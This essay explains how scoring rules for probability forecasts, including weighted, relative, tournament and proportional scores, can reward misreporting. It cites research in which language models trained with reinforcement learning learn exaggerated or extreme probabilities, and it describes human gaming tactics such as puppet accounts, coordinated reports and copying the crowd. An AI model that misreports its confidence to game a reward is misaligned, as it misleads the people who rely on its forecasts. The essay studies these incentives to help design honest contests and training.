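# Strategic misreporting under relative, tournament and time-weighted scoring of AI forecasters

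## Honest probabilities and how scores reward them

Probability forecasting means attaching numbers such as 80% to events that have not happened yet: an election, a ceasefire, a basketball game. When the outcome is in, a formula compares the number with what happened and gives the forecaster a score. In 2017 the data-science company Kaggle ran a contest of this kind on the US men's college basketball tournament. The statistician Andrew Landgraf won it against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by his employer. Landgraf had a model of how likely each team was to win each game, but he did not simply submit its probabilities. As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, recount, he also modelled what his rivals would probably submit, and then searched for the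 entry most likely to finish in the top five, where the prizes were. By his own estimate, which the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces, his model's average probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a prize. The optimised submission raised that to 25%. (It consisted of two entries, so some of the gain may come from holding a second ticket.)

By 2026 the same annual contest drew 3,485 entries, and one competitor learned what looks like the opposite lesson. In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, LaRock (2026) describes wanting to lower a favourite's 93% to leave room for an upset, doing the algebra, and finding that any such adjustment makes the score worse on average. Both competitors are right, because LaRock was analysing the average score while Landgraf was analysing the chance of a prize, and the best report for each can differ.

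### Scoring rules

A scoring rule S(p, x) is a formula that turns a stated probability p and an outcome x into a number, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the highest expected score, calculated using q, by stating p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that such rules encourage the forecaster to be careful as well as honest. The idea dates from weather forecasting in the 1950s. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), it grew during the 1970s into a general method with uses in economics and psychology.

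Two rules do most of the work in practice:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-x)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = x\ln p + (1-x)\ln(1-p)$$

The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better and anyone who wants a reward uses its negative. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and higher is better. For the Brier score, properness takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a penalty of

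$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is the uncertainty of the event, which no choice of p can reduce. The term before it is the penalty for misreporting, which is 0.01 for a report ten percentage points from the belief and 0.04 for a report twenty points away. LaRock's adjustments could therefore only worsen the score on average, if the model's original probabilities were right.

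The table considers a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. Its scores come from the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website that rescales the log score so that a report of 50% earns 0 and a certain, correct forecast earns 100. The last column gives the expected Brier score for the same reports.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
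|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 | 0.170 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 | 0.160 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 0.170 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 0.196 |

The honest report has the best score in both expected-score columns. But if the event happens, which the forecaster considers 80% likely, the 99% report scores best.

Many scoring formulas that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability placed on the correct outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes a fair die has about a 17% chance of showing a six. Stating 17% earns 0.72 on average, but stating 5% earns 0.80, and stating 0% earns even more. The same fault appears in AI training. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one "trains the answer, not the probability" (*SanSi*, 2026), because a model that can spread probability over several answers maximizes its expected reward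 by putting it all on one.

Unlike properness, which is a property of a scoring formula, calibration is a property of a forecaster's track record. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers often sort forecasts into ten bins, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If 28.5% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 28.5% every time has a calibration error of zero but gives no information about which events are more likely. Proper scores also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones, and on such a set that forecaster would get a mediocre Brier score of 0.204, against 0.25 for always saying 50%.

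### Three tests for a modified reward

Contest organisers and AI developers often modify the plain score before using it to reward forecasters. They add terms to it, multiply it, or use it to rank forecasters, and these changes affect honesty quite differently.

Adding a term that the forecaster's report cannot affect does not change which report p has the highest expected score, because the term's expected value is the same for every p. The term can depend on the outcome and on other people's forecasts. It might be a fixed fee, a penalty applied whenever the event happens, or minus the average score of rivals, as in a peer score. If Metaculus took 50 points from everybody whenever the event happened, the forecaster in the table would expect 40 points less in every row and would still do best by stating 80%. Witkowski and colleagues use this fact to design honest contests. Whether the report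 really has no effect on the term needs checking, because if rivals can see a forecast and copy it, the forecast affects their scores and honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be best.

Multiplying is riskier. Suppose the reward is the score times a weight, w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it does not. For any proper rule S, the best report is then no longer q but

$$r = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0 (1-q)}.$$

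The proof takes three lines. Write Z for the denominator, which is positive and does not depend on p:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected reward} &= w_1 q\,S(p,1) + w_0(1-q)\,S(p,0)\\
&= Z\,\big[\,r\,S(p,1) + (1-r)\,S(p,0)\,\big]\\
&\le Z\,\big[\,r\,S(r,1) + (1-r)\,S(r,0)\,\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The bracket in the middle line is the expected score of someone who believes r. Since S is proper, that person does best by stating r, so our forecaster also does best by stating r, despite believing q.

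If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, and the reward counts three times as much when the event happens, the best report is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. With the Brier score, the honest 20% has an expected weighted penalty of 0.416, and reporting 43% lowers it to 0.343. In terms of odds, the weights multiply the forecaster's odds by w₁/w₀, which here turns 1 to 4 into 3 to 4. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and even a ratio of 1.1 moves an honest 50% to 52.4%.

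Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, state the result for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as inflation or rainfall, and credit it to work by Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011. They focus on the extreme case where w₀ is zero, so only forecasts made before a disaster count. The formula then gives 100% for any belief above zero. In their words, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." Evaluators can easily make the mistake of scoring this way in good faith. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, point out that someone who cares about dangerous weather may find it natural to check only the forecasts issued when dangerous weather came.

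A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows that scoring only the cases with extreme outcomes can reward misreporting. Two simulated forecasters had the same information. One reported the true distribution of each outcome, while the other, the "extremist", shifted that distribution far upwards every time. Over all 10,000 cases, the average log penalty (lower is better) was 1.22 for the first forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the cases whose outcomes fell in roughly the top 5%, the extremist did better, with an average of 1.88 against 2.30.

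A weight that is the same for both outcomes is harmless, since the formula returns q when w₁ = w₀. A question can count double, or a forecast made in March can count half as much as one made in May, as long as the organiser fixes the weights in advance. But a scoring scheme can have outcome-dependent weights that nobody wrote down. If a question closes as soon as the event happens, averaging over the days it was open gives each early day more weight when the event comes soon. Dividing each forecaster's score by everyone's total, so that the shares add up to one, can also create such weights. Witkowski and colleagues note that the total may differ between outcomes, which biases reports towards the less likely one.

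The remaining kind of change passes the score through a curve or a ranking, which generally makes honest reporting suboptimal too. A straight line with a positive slope is safe. Curves cause trouble because properness only guarantees that honesty maximises the average score, and the average of a curved function also depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose the reward on a single question is the square of 1 − (p − x)². Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives a best report of 3q − 1, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 60% then does best by reporting 80%. One who believes 80% does best by reporting 100%, which gives an expected reward of 0.80, compared with 0.763 for honesty. A curve that bends the other way, such as a square root, penalises spread and moves the best report towards 50%.

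A ranking has the same effect more abruptly, because only who comes out ahead counts. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, and only the better score wins. If both report honestly, the one who says 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. Saying 95% instead raises the chance of winning to 80%. Contestants seem to have worked this out themselves. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341 in an earlier edition of the Kaggle contest, advised others to gamble more by adjusting a few games by hand, and remarked that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done so.

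### Training a model on its own forecasts

Human contestants have to notice such incentives before they can exploit them, but an AI model that learns from its scores need not. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it produces. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took questions whose outcomes they already knew and showed a language model only news from before a cutoff date. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each ending in a probability. The answers differed because sampling is partly random. A program scored each answer against the outcome, then subtracted the average score of the eight to get that answer's advantage. A small change to the model's parameters then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

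This can teach honest probabilities even though any single outcome rewards exaggeration. Suppose the evidence supports 75% and the model produces three answers, 60%, 75% and 90%. If the event happens, their advantages under the negative Brier score are −0.083, +0.015 and +0.068, so the update favours 90% most. If it doesn't happen, they are +0.218, +0.015 and −0.233, so the update favours 60% most. Over many such questions, with the event happening in three out of four, the advantages average −0.0075, +0.015 and −0.0075, so only the honest answer is favoured. This result holds only if the rare large penalties keep their full size relative to the frequent small gains.

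With proper rewards, the method does improve calibration. Before training, the model that Turtel and colleagues used had an expected calibration error of 0.110 on 965 held-out questions. Training on the log score reduced this to 0.043, and training on the Brier score reduced it to 0.057. A third proper rule, which puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50%, reduced it only to 0.095. The same report is best under all three rules, but properness doesn't determine how close a limited amount of training will get to that optimum. Each figure comes from a single training run, so I would not read much into the gap between log and Brier.

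A forecaster misreports when it states a probability other than the one its information supports, whether by intent or because training rewarded it. This definition covers a person who believes 80% and says 95%, and also a model, which may have no separate, private belief to conceal. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition precise for models that search for their own evidence by splitting a forecast's shortfall into two gaps. The information gap comes from evidence the model never found, and the reporting gap is the difference between the best forecast given the evidence it did find and the probability it stated. Misreporting is the reporting gap, which nobody can observe directly on one question because nobody knows the best forecast. Evidence of it has to come from long records or from comparing models that differ only in their reward.

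A model can learn to misreport without planning to deceive. Training favours whatever maximises the reward, so if a weight makes 43% the best report for evidence that supports 20%, answers near 43% will earn more on average and become more common. A flawed score can have a milder effect on people. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worry about forecasters who don't want to game such a score but treat it as feedback on how well they are doing. They also observe that forecasting platforms do not train their human forecasters from scratch. People already have habits of judgement, which a bad score can only modify, but a model may learn how to state probabilities largely from the score itself.

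Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran one of the cleaner comparisons in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using questions with known answers instead of future events. They trained one version of a small model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earned the same reward as a known answer. They trained another with that reward minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. On the training task, the two were about equally accurate (63.0% and 62.1%), but their calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.03. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's calibration error before this training was 0.40. Right-or-wrong training raised it to 0.46, while training with the Brier term lowered it to 0.21.

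The choice of the Brier score matters here because the model picks both the answer and the confidence. With honest confidence, an answer that has probability c of being right scores c − c(1 − c) = c² on average, so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected score. With the log score instead, an answer with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the model could get 0 by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. The log score, though proper, can therefore favor a useless answer with accurate confidence.

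In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model's forecasts of real events with the negative Brier score, which is strictly proper. One version of their training also divided the rewards on each question by their spread, a standard step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model trained this way generated reasoning that described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero", and then answered 0.000. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share below 10% or above 90% was 7.9%.

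## Scores measured against other forecasters

Raw scores depend heavily on which questions a forecaster answers. Someone who forecasts only one-sided elections will get better Brier scores than an equally skilled forecaster who forecasts close ones. Forecasting platforms therefore often subtract other people's scores on the same question. This doesn't change the incentive to report honestly if a forecaster's own report has no effect on the amount subtracted, but some natural-looking ways of comparing forecasters break that condition.

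### The peer score

Metaculus calls its version the peer score. Write L(p, x) for the log score of a report p when the outcome is x, and p₁ to p_N for the N other forecasts on the same question. Then

$$\text{peer score} = 100\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[L(p,x)-L(p_j,x)\big].$$

A positive peer score means the forecaster did better than the others on average. In each comparison between two forecasters, one gains what the other loses, so the peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Since Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, peer scores on such questions lie between −691 and +691. The platform normally averages the score over the time a question is open, but the issue of honesty arises even when the score is taken at a single moment.

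Kilgour and Gerchak proposed the idea in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), about two decades before the platform used it. Their rule pays each forecaster a proper score minus the average score of all the others. They suggested uses including bets between several parties and surveys with a fixed budget. The worse forecasters pay the better ones, so an organiser who also pays each participant a flat fee knows the total cost in advance.

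With the log score, the rule behaves like a bet. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, compares the forecasters to "Kelly" bettors, gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose a forecaster at 80%, with a single rival at 60%, stakes 80% of some money on the event and 20% against it, at the odds the rival considers fair. The money grows by a third if the event happens and halves if it doesn't. The natural logarithms of 4/3 and 1/2, times 100, are +28.8 and −69.3, which are the forecaster's two possible peer scores.

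The proof that honesty is optimal takes one line. For a forecaster who believes q, the expected peer score is

$$100\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(p,X)]\;-\;\frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_q[L(p_j,X)].$$

Only the first term contains p, so the best report is p = q, as under the plain log score. The table shows this for a forecaster who believes the probability is 80%.

| Report | Peer score if the event happens (rival at 60%) | Peer score if it does not (rival at 60%) | Expected (rival at 60%) | Expected (rival at 95%) |
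|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4.8 |
| 70% | +15.4 | −28.8 | +6.6 | +11.4 |
| 80% | +28.8 | −69.3 | +9.2 | +14.0 |
| 90% | +40.5 | −138.6 | +4.7 | +9.5 |

Replacing the rival at 60% with one at 95% adds 4.8 points to every row, because the forecaster expects the second rival to do worse. The honest report still has the highest expected score, so the forecaster doesn't need to guess the rival's forecast. This assumes that the forecaster wants a high expected score, not a prize for finishing first.

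### Benchmarks that include one's own report

Before March 2024, Metaculus tournaments used a different formula, the Relative score. It was log₂ p − log₂ m, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and m is the median probability given to it by all the other forecasters. In a document on its design choices, Metaculus explains that the crowd's forecast is very hard to beat, so most people had negative Relative scores. Many found this demoralising and were discouraged from entering tournaments. The peer score averages zero by construction, and it lets Metaculus change how it combines forecasts without affecting anyone's score. Metaculus credits Nuño Sempere, one of the two critics of forecasting platforms cited earlier, with first suggesting the idea.

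The Relative score, taken on its own, also kept honesty optimal, and by the same proof. But the proof depends on the word "other". Suppose an organiser subtracts the score of the crowd's average forecast and leaves each forecaster's own report in that average. Take five forecasters, one of whom believes 80% while the other four average 50%. With the negative Brier score, that forecaster's reward is

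$$(m-x)^2-(p-x)^2,\qquad m=\frac{p+4\times 0.5}{5}.$$

If a forecaster believes the probability is 80% and reports p, and the crowd average is m, the expected score is (m − 0.8)² − (p − 0.8)². The event's own uncertainty adds the same amount to the crowd's and the forecaster's Brier scores, so it cancels. An honest report of 80% makes the crowd average 56% and gives an expected score of 0.0576. Reporting 75% raises the forecaster's own expected Brier score by 0.0025, but it also lowers the crowd average to 55%, further from what the forecaster believes. The expected score rises to 0.0600, the highest that any report can achieve.

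With n forecasters, the same algebra gives a best report of (nq + a)/(n + 1), where q is the forecaster's belief and a is the average of the others' reports. The distortion therefore shrinks quickly as the crowd grows. With a hundred forecasters, if the others average 50%, the best report for a belief of 80% is 79.7%, a negligible difference.

Sempere and Lawsen treat the crowd's Brier score as outside the forecaster's control when they analyse the relative Brier score on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. That is a fair approximation when a question has many forecasters, but it is exact only if the crowd forecast excludes the forecaster's own report. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the relative Brier score as the average difference between a forecaster's score and each other forecaster's score. This is Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, and it needs no approximation because the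 other scores don't depend on the forecaster's own report.

Averaging the scores, instead of scoring the average forecast, works even if the forecaster's own score goes into the average. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, write Kilgour and Gerchak's rule in this form. If S_i is the score of forecaster i, then

$$S_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}S_k=\frac{n-1}{n}\left[S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}S_k\right].$$

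With five forecasters, subtracting an average score that includes the forecaster's own cancels a fifth of that score, leaving 0.8 times the usual comparison with the others. This factor is the same for both outcomes, so it doesn't change the best report. But a report that enters the average *forecast* changes the benchmark's accuracy, and a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd gains by making the benchmark less accurate.

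Including the forecaster's own report in the median would cause a subtler problem. If two rivals report 50% and 90%, any report between those numbers is the median of the three and scores zero, whatever happens. A forecaster who believes 80% cannot gain by lying, but loses nothing if the lie stays between 50% and 90%. The rule is therefore still proper in this case, but not strictly proper.

### Dividing by everyone's scores

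An organiser dividing a prize pool may want positive shares that add up to one. The obvious way to get them is to divide each forecaster's score by the total. Witkowski and colleagues show with a small example how this goes wrong. Two forecasters each get a score of 1 − (p − x)² and split the prize in proportion to their scores. The first thinks the probability is 50% and is sure that the second will report 100%.

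If the event doesn't happen, the second forecaster scores zero and the first takes the whole prize with any report below 100%. The first forecaster's report therefore matters only if the event happens. In that case, an honest report of 50% earns 0.75/1.75 of the prize, or about 43%, while a report of 80% earns 0.96/1.96, or about 49%. Averaged over both outcomes, the honest report earns 71% of the prize, a report of 80% earns 74%, and a report of 99% earns 75%.

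In a large crowd, forecasters usually gain by shifting their reports the other way, towards the outcome the crowd thinks unlikely. Suppose everybody believes and reports 80%. The typical score is then 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so after the division a given improvement in one's own score counts about 2.7 times as much if the event doesn't happen. With weights of 1/0.96 and 1/0.36, the formula for outcome-dependent weights gives 60% as the best report for one forecaster if the rest keep reporting 80%. If everyone reasons this way, the crowd's total changes as well, and reports settle at about 70%, ten points below what everyone believes.

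### Rivals who know something

Rivals' reports are usually related to the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely will expect a competent rival to report a higher probability if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. This affects the incentive to report honestly under rules that multiply the forecaster's score by rivals' reports, but not under a rule that only subtracts rivals' scores, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, however closely the two quantities are related.

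Witkowski and colleagues distinguish two standards of incentive compatibility, and the peer score meets both. The weaker one requires honesty to be the best strategy for every fixed set of rival reports. Kilgour and Gerchak used this standard, as did later work on betting. It suits people who would not change their minds on hearing each other's forecasts, an assumption the literature calls "immutable beliefs". The stronger standard requires honesty to be the best strategy however rivals' reports relate to the outcome, even if the forecaster thinks a rival already knows the answer.

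One simple payment that meets only the weaker standard multiplies a forecaster's quadratic score by a rival's stated probability. If the rival's report is a fixed number, it only rescales the score, which gives the forecaster no reason to misreport. But if the rival always knows the outcome and reports it, the multiplier is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The forecaster's score then counts only when the event happens, so the best report is 100% for any belief above zero.

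An ordinary amount of information is enough to cause trouble, as a longer example by Witkowski and colleagues shows. Four forecasters start from a probability of 50%, and each sees a private clue. The clue points to the right outcome 80% of the time for one expert and 70% of the time for three "rookies". The scoring scheme, from a family that Lambert and others proposed in 2008, compares forecasters in pairs. It multiplies the difference between a pair's scores by

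$$\frac{z+z'+0.1}{2.1},$$

where z and z′ are the reports of the two forecasters outside the pair. For fixed z and z′ the scheme is perfectly honest. Honest rookies, though, say 70% after a favourable clue and 30% after an unfavourable one. For the expert, the multiplier is therefore 0.714 if both outsiders saw favourable clues, 0.524 if their clues disagreed, and 0.333 if both saw unfavourable ones. Favourable clues are more common when the event is going to happen, so the expert's score counts 0.6 on average if it happens and 0.448 if it doesn't. An expert with a favourable clue believes 80%, and the best report is

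$$\frac{0.6\times 0.8}{0.6\times 0.8+0.448\times 0.2}\approx 84.3\%.$$

The expert has better information than anyone else in the contest but still gains by exaggerating. The expert doesn't need to calculate carefully, since any report slightly above 80% does better than reporting 80%.

Stakes can have the same effect. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a betting scheme in which players choose how much to wager and are paid according to how their Brier scores compare with the stake-weighted average. A player's own score is weighted by the stake times one minus the player's share of the pool. If other people bet more when the event is going to happen, the player's share is smaller in that outcome and the score counts for more. A player who believes the probability is 50%, and whose stake is 5% of the pool when the event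 happens and 10% when it doesn't, would do best to report 51.4%. Lambert and colleagues describe the bias as slight, and it disappears as each player's share of the pool shrinks.

Organisers have few alternatives to the subtractive form. Witkowski and colleagues restate a theorem from the 2008 work that applies when payments vary smoothly with the reports, add up to a fixed total, treat all forecasters alike and make honesty the best strategy when rivals' reports are fixed. If it is also true that no forecaster can raise their own expected payment in a way that raises someone else's, each forecaster's payment must be a constant plus their own score minus the average of the others' scores. The theorem does not apply to the pairwise scheme, because each report there also sets the stakes for other forecasters, so one forecaster's gain can come with another's.

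### Second accounts, partners and rivals who react

Even the peer score rewards honest reporting only when a forecaster controls a single report. Because rivals' scores count against a forecaster, lowering them helps as much as raising one's own. Sempere and Lawsen point out that someone could open puppet accounts and have them make bad forecasts. In the example with a single rival at 60%, adding one puppet that forecasts 1% would raise the main account's expected peer score from 9.2 to about 164. The main account still does best by reporting 80%, but the puppet's false forecast distorts the crowd's average for anyone who uses it.

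A forecaster can gain from extra accounts even when reporting honestly on all of them. Lambert and colleagues note that Kilgour and Gerchak's rule encourages people to enter under several names. Someone who outscores four rivals by an average of 10 points gets 10 points from one account, but 16 in total from two accounts with the same forecast.

Separate people can also coordinate. Chun and Shachter prove that under the common proper scoring rules, two forecasters who disagree can always earn more in total, whichever outcome occurs, by agreeing on a report somewhere between their beliefs. If one believes 20% and the other 80%, honest reports give them a combined Brier penalty of 0.68 in either case. If both say 50%, the penalty is 0.50. When each forecaster is rewarded relative to the others and three outsiders take part, the pair keeps 0.135 of that 0.18 saving, and the outsiders together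 lose the same amount. The gain vanishes only if everybody joins, because the whole group's rewards add up to zero. An intermediary such as a web portal could collect honest forecasts, submit coordinated ones in their place and keep a guaranteed profit.

A more common problem needs no puppets or partners. The proof for the peer score assumes that rivals cannot see a forecast and react to it. Some contests make sure of this. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, AI agents commit to their forecasts by submitting a cryptographic fingerprint before the deadline, and reveal the numbers only afterwards. Each agent's reward is the Brier score of the market price on Polymarket, a prediction market, minus the agent's own. A forecast of 80% against a price of 60% earns 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the event happens. The agents do not trade on that market as part of the contest, so their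 forecasts don't move the benchmark. (The formula alone would not stop an agent's owner from trading there separately to push the price the wrong way.)

Open platforms rarely offer such protection. On Good Judgment Open, according to Sempere and Lawsen, forecasters can see each other's probabilities. By default, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for only the first two or three days on most questions. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents by replaying several months of news while they keep updating their forecasts. In a multi-agent version, each agent's score is relative to its competitors', and the agents can see the group's predictions starting the next day.

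A rival who reacts to the forecaster's report creates the same problem as a crowd average that includes that report. Suppose the rival starts at 60% and moves halfway towards whatever the forecaster says, and the reward is the difference between their Brier scores. This is the earlier calculation with n = 2, so the best report for a belief of 80% is (2 × 0.8 + 0.6)/3, or about 73%. If the rival copies the forecast exactly, every report earns zero. When forecasts stand for weeks, a forecaster can also choose when to be honest. Lambert and colleagues cite work showing that strategic traders in prediction markets, who watch each other's moves, may hold back what they know or spread false beliefs before acting on their true ones.

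## Choosing questions, copying the crowd and hiding information

A peer score gives a forecaster no reason to misreport a probability, as long as rivals don't react to it. But the score also affects which questions forecasters answer, how much work they put into them, whether they explain their forecasts and when they post them. The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy doesn't cover these decisions, and they can leave a contest with poor information even when the probabilities are honest.

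### Which questions to answer

Sempere and Lawsen start with the plain Brier score, averaged over the questions a forecaster has chosen to answer. Suppose a forecaster's average is 0.09. An honest forecast of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is above 0.09 whenever q is between 10% and 90%. The forecaster should therefore skip every such question, even when they know the exact probability. A correct forecast of 30%, for example, has an expected penalty of 0.21. Any forecast between 30% and 70% makes the average worse whether or not the event happens, because its penalty is always above 0.3 squared, which is 0.09.

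Subtracting the crowd's score removes the penalty for hard questions, but forecasters still have a reason to be selective about which questions they answer. If a forecaster believes q and the crowd says m, the expected advantage over the crowd is (q − m)². Someone who beats the crowd by 0.05 on average, roughly Sempere and Lawsen's figure for good forecasters, lowers that average by answering any question on which they are within 22 percentage points of the crowd. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and the forecaster knows it will not happen, the forecaster gains 0.0025 by correcting the crowd, a twentieth of the usual advantage. In a forum discussion of the problem, Sempere gave the example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. The difference between 3% and almost 0% matters for a disaster of that size, but correcting it could add almost nothing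 to a forecaster's score.

The problem comes from averaging. Forty questions with an advantage of 0.05 each add up to 2. Adding one with an advantage of 0.0025 raises the sum to 2.0025 but lowers the average from 0.05 to 0.0488. If the contest adds up relative scores and counts a skipped question as zero, any expected advantage makes a question worth answering. Adding up raw Brier penalties would fail, because someone who answered nothing would get the best total. Forecasters still have limited time, so they will work hardest where the crowd looks most wrong. A developer at Cultivate Labs, the company behind Good Judgment Open's software, argued in the same discussion that a platform should want this, and that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. For neglected questions, Sempere proposed multiplying the score by a larger fixed amount on the important ones, which leaves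 honest reporting optimal.

Metaculus found another problem with averages when it designed a ranking for people who prefer to concentrate on a few questions. When it ranked people by average peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. The final version adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until a forecaster has 40. Up to that point, the total is always divided by 40, so any positive score helps, as it would in a ranking by sum. Beyond it, the ranking uses an ordinary average, and a forecaster who averages +20 over 40 questions drops to 19.8 by adding a question worth +10. Metaculus acknowledges that this may discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It has considered letting people declare, irreversibly and before their first forecast on a question,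 whether it will count. Its tournaments rank people by the sum of their scores.

### Copying the crowd

Someone who knows nothing about a question can still earn a good relative score by repeating the crowd's average. Let n forecasters report p₁ to pₙ, with average m. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x)^2=(m-x)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-m)^2.$$

The left side is the average member's Brier penalty, and the first term on the right is the copier's. The last term measures how spread out the forecasts are and cannot be negative. So the copier's penalty is lower than the average member's whatever happens, unless all the forecasts are the same. With forecasts of 40%, 60% and 80%, copying the average of 60% gives a penalty 0.027 below the average member's, whether or not the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen prove the result from convexity. The Brier penalty curves upwards, so the penalty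 of an average forecast is at most the average of the penalties. The same is true of the log score.

The Cultivate Labs developer replied that copying is pointless on its platforms because it earns the same as not forecasting. That is true if the benchmark is the score of the crowd's forecast, but if it is the average of the members' scores, as in the peer score, the copier earns the difference between the two. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a betting scheme by Chen and colleagues that removes this gain by comparing each player with the combined forecast of all the others. Metaculus made the opposite change when it replaced the Relative score with the peer score. Its crowd forecast is a median, so copying it does not guarantee a gain on a single question. If three people say 10%, 10% and 90% and the event happens, the median's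 penalty is 0.81, while the members' average penalty is 0.54. Over many questions, though, the crowd's forecast has a positive peer score, as the platform's Scores FAQ explains.

Even a copier with a score of zero could win money under the old tournament rules. A forecaster's share of the prizes depended on the exponential of their total Relative score, multiplied by their coverage, the fraction of the time they had a forecast standing. A copier's total was zero, which gives an exponential of 1, while most people who tried to do better scored below zero. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple program that copied the crowd would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. Ten friends running the same program would almost certainly have won most of the money.

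In November 2021, Metaculus responded with the Hidden Period, during which the site hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a question. Organisers can also count only this period towards coverage. In a worked example with a $1,000 prize pool and the crowd's forecast hidden for half the time, the copying program wins $68 if coverage counts throughout and nothing if it counts only during the Hidden Period. A cleverer program would enter 50% while the crowd's forecast is hidden and copy it afterwards. In Metaculus's preliminary analysis of two tournaments, hiding the forecast for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put this program in the bottom half. Metaculus also wants to publish the crowd's forecast, so it does not hide it for the whole question. A "spot" score usually counts only the forecast standing when the crowd's forecast is revealed, so forecasters cannot see the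 crowd's forecast in time to copy it.

Copying also makes the crowd's average forecast slower to respond to news, because people who copy to collect easy points tend not to come back and update. Suppose ten informed forecasters and ten copiers all forecast 30%, and news then moves the informed ones to 60%. If the copiers don't update, the average rises only to 45%. This inertia has some value when newcomers are wrong, because it limits how far they move the average.

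### The dispute over paying for volume

In 2021, bloggers and Metaculus argued publicly about whether its points rewarded the wrong kind of effort. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Zvi Mowshowitz had considered using Metaculus forecasts in a weekly coronavirus roundup but found the scoring off-putting. Ross Rheingans-Yoo explained the objection in more detail. Both accepted that the points were proper, meaning that anyone who answered a question should state their true belief, but they objected to how the points affected whether people answered and how carefully. On many questions even the worst possible answer earned points, so someone who made a thousand random guesses, spending a second on each, would outscore someone who spent an hour on one good forecast. On PredictIt, a real-money prediction market, the same guesses would lose a lot of money.

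Metaculus's founder, Aguirre (2021), answered the critics in February with *A Primer on the Metaculus Scoring Rule*, which defended a slightly generous score. In *Mantic Monday*'s summary, Aguirre argues that more predictions make the site more useful, and that accurate answers still earn far more points than bad ones. Anyone who wants points without doing research does best to copy the crowd, which leaves the crowd's forecast unchanged. The main harm from copying is that it makes the agreement look stronger than it is.

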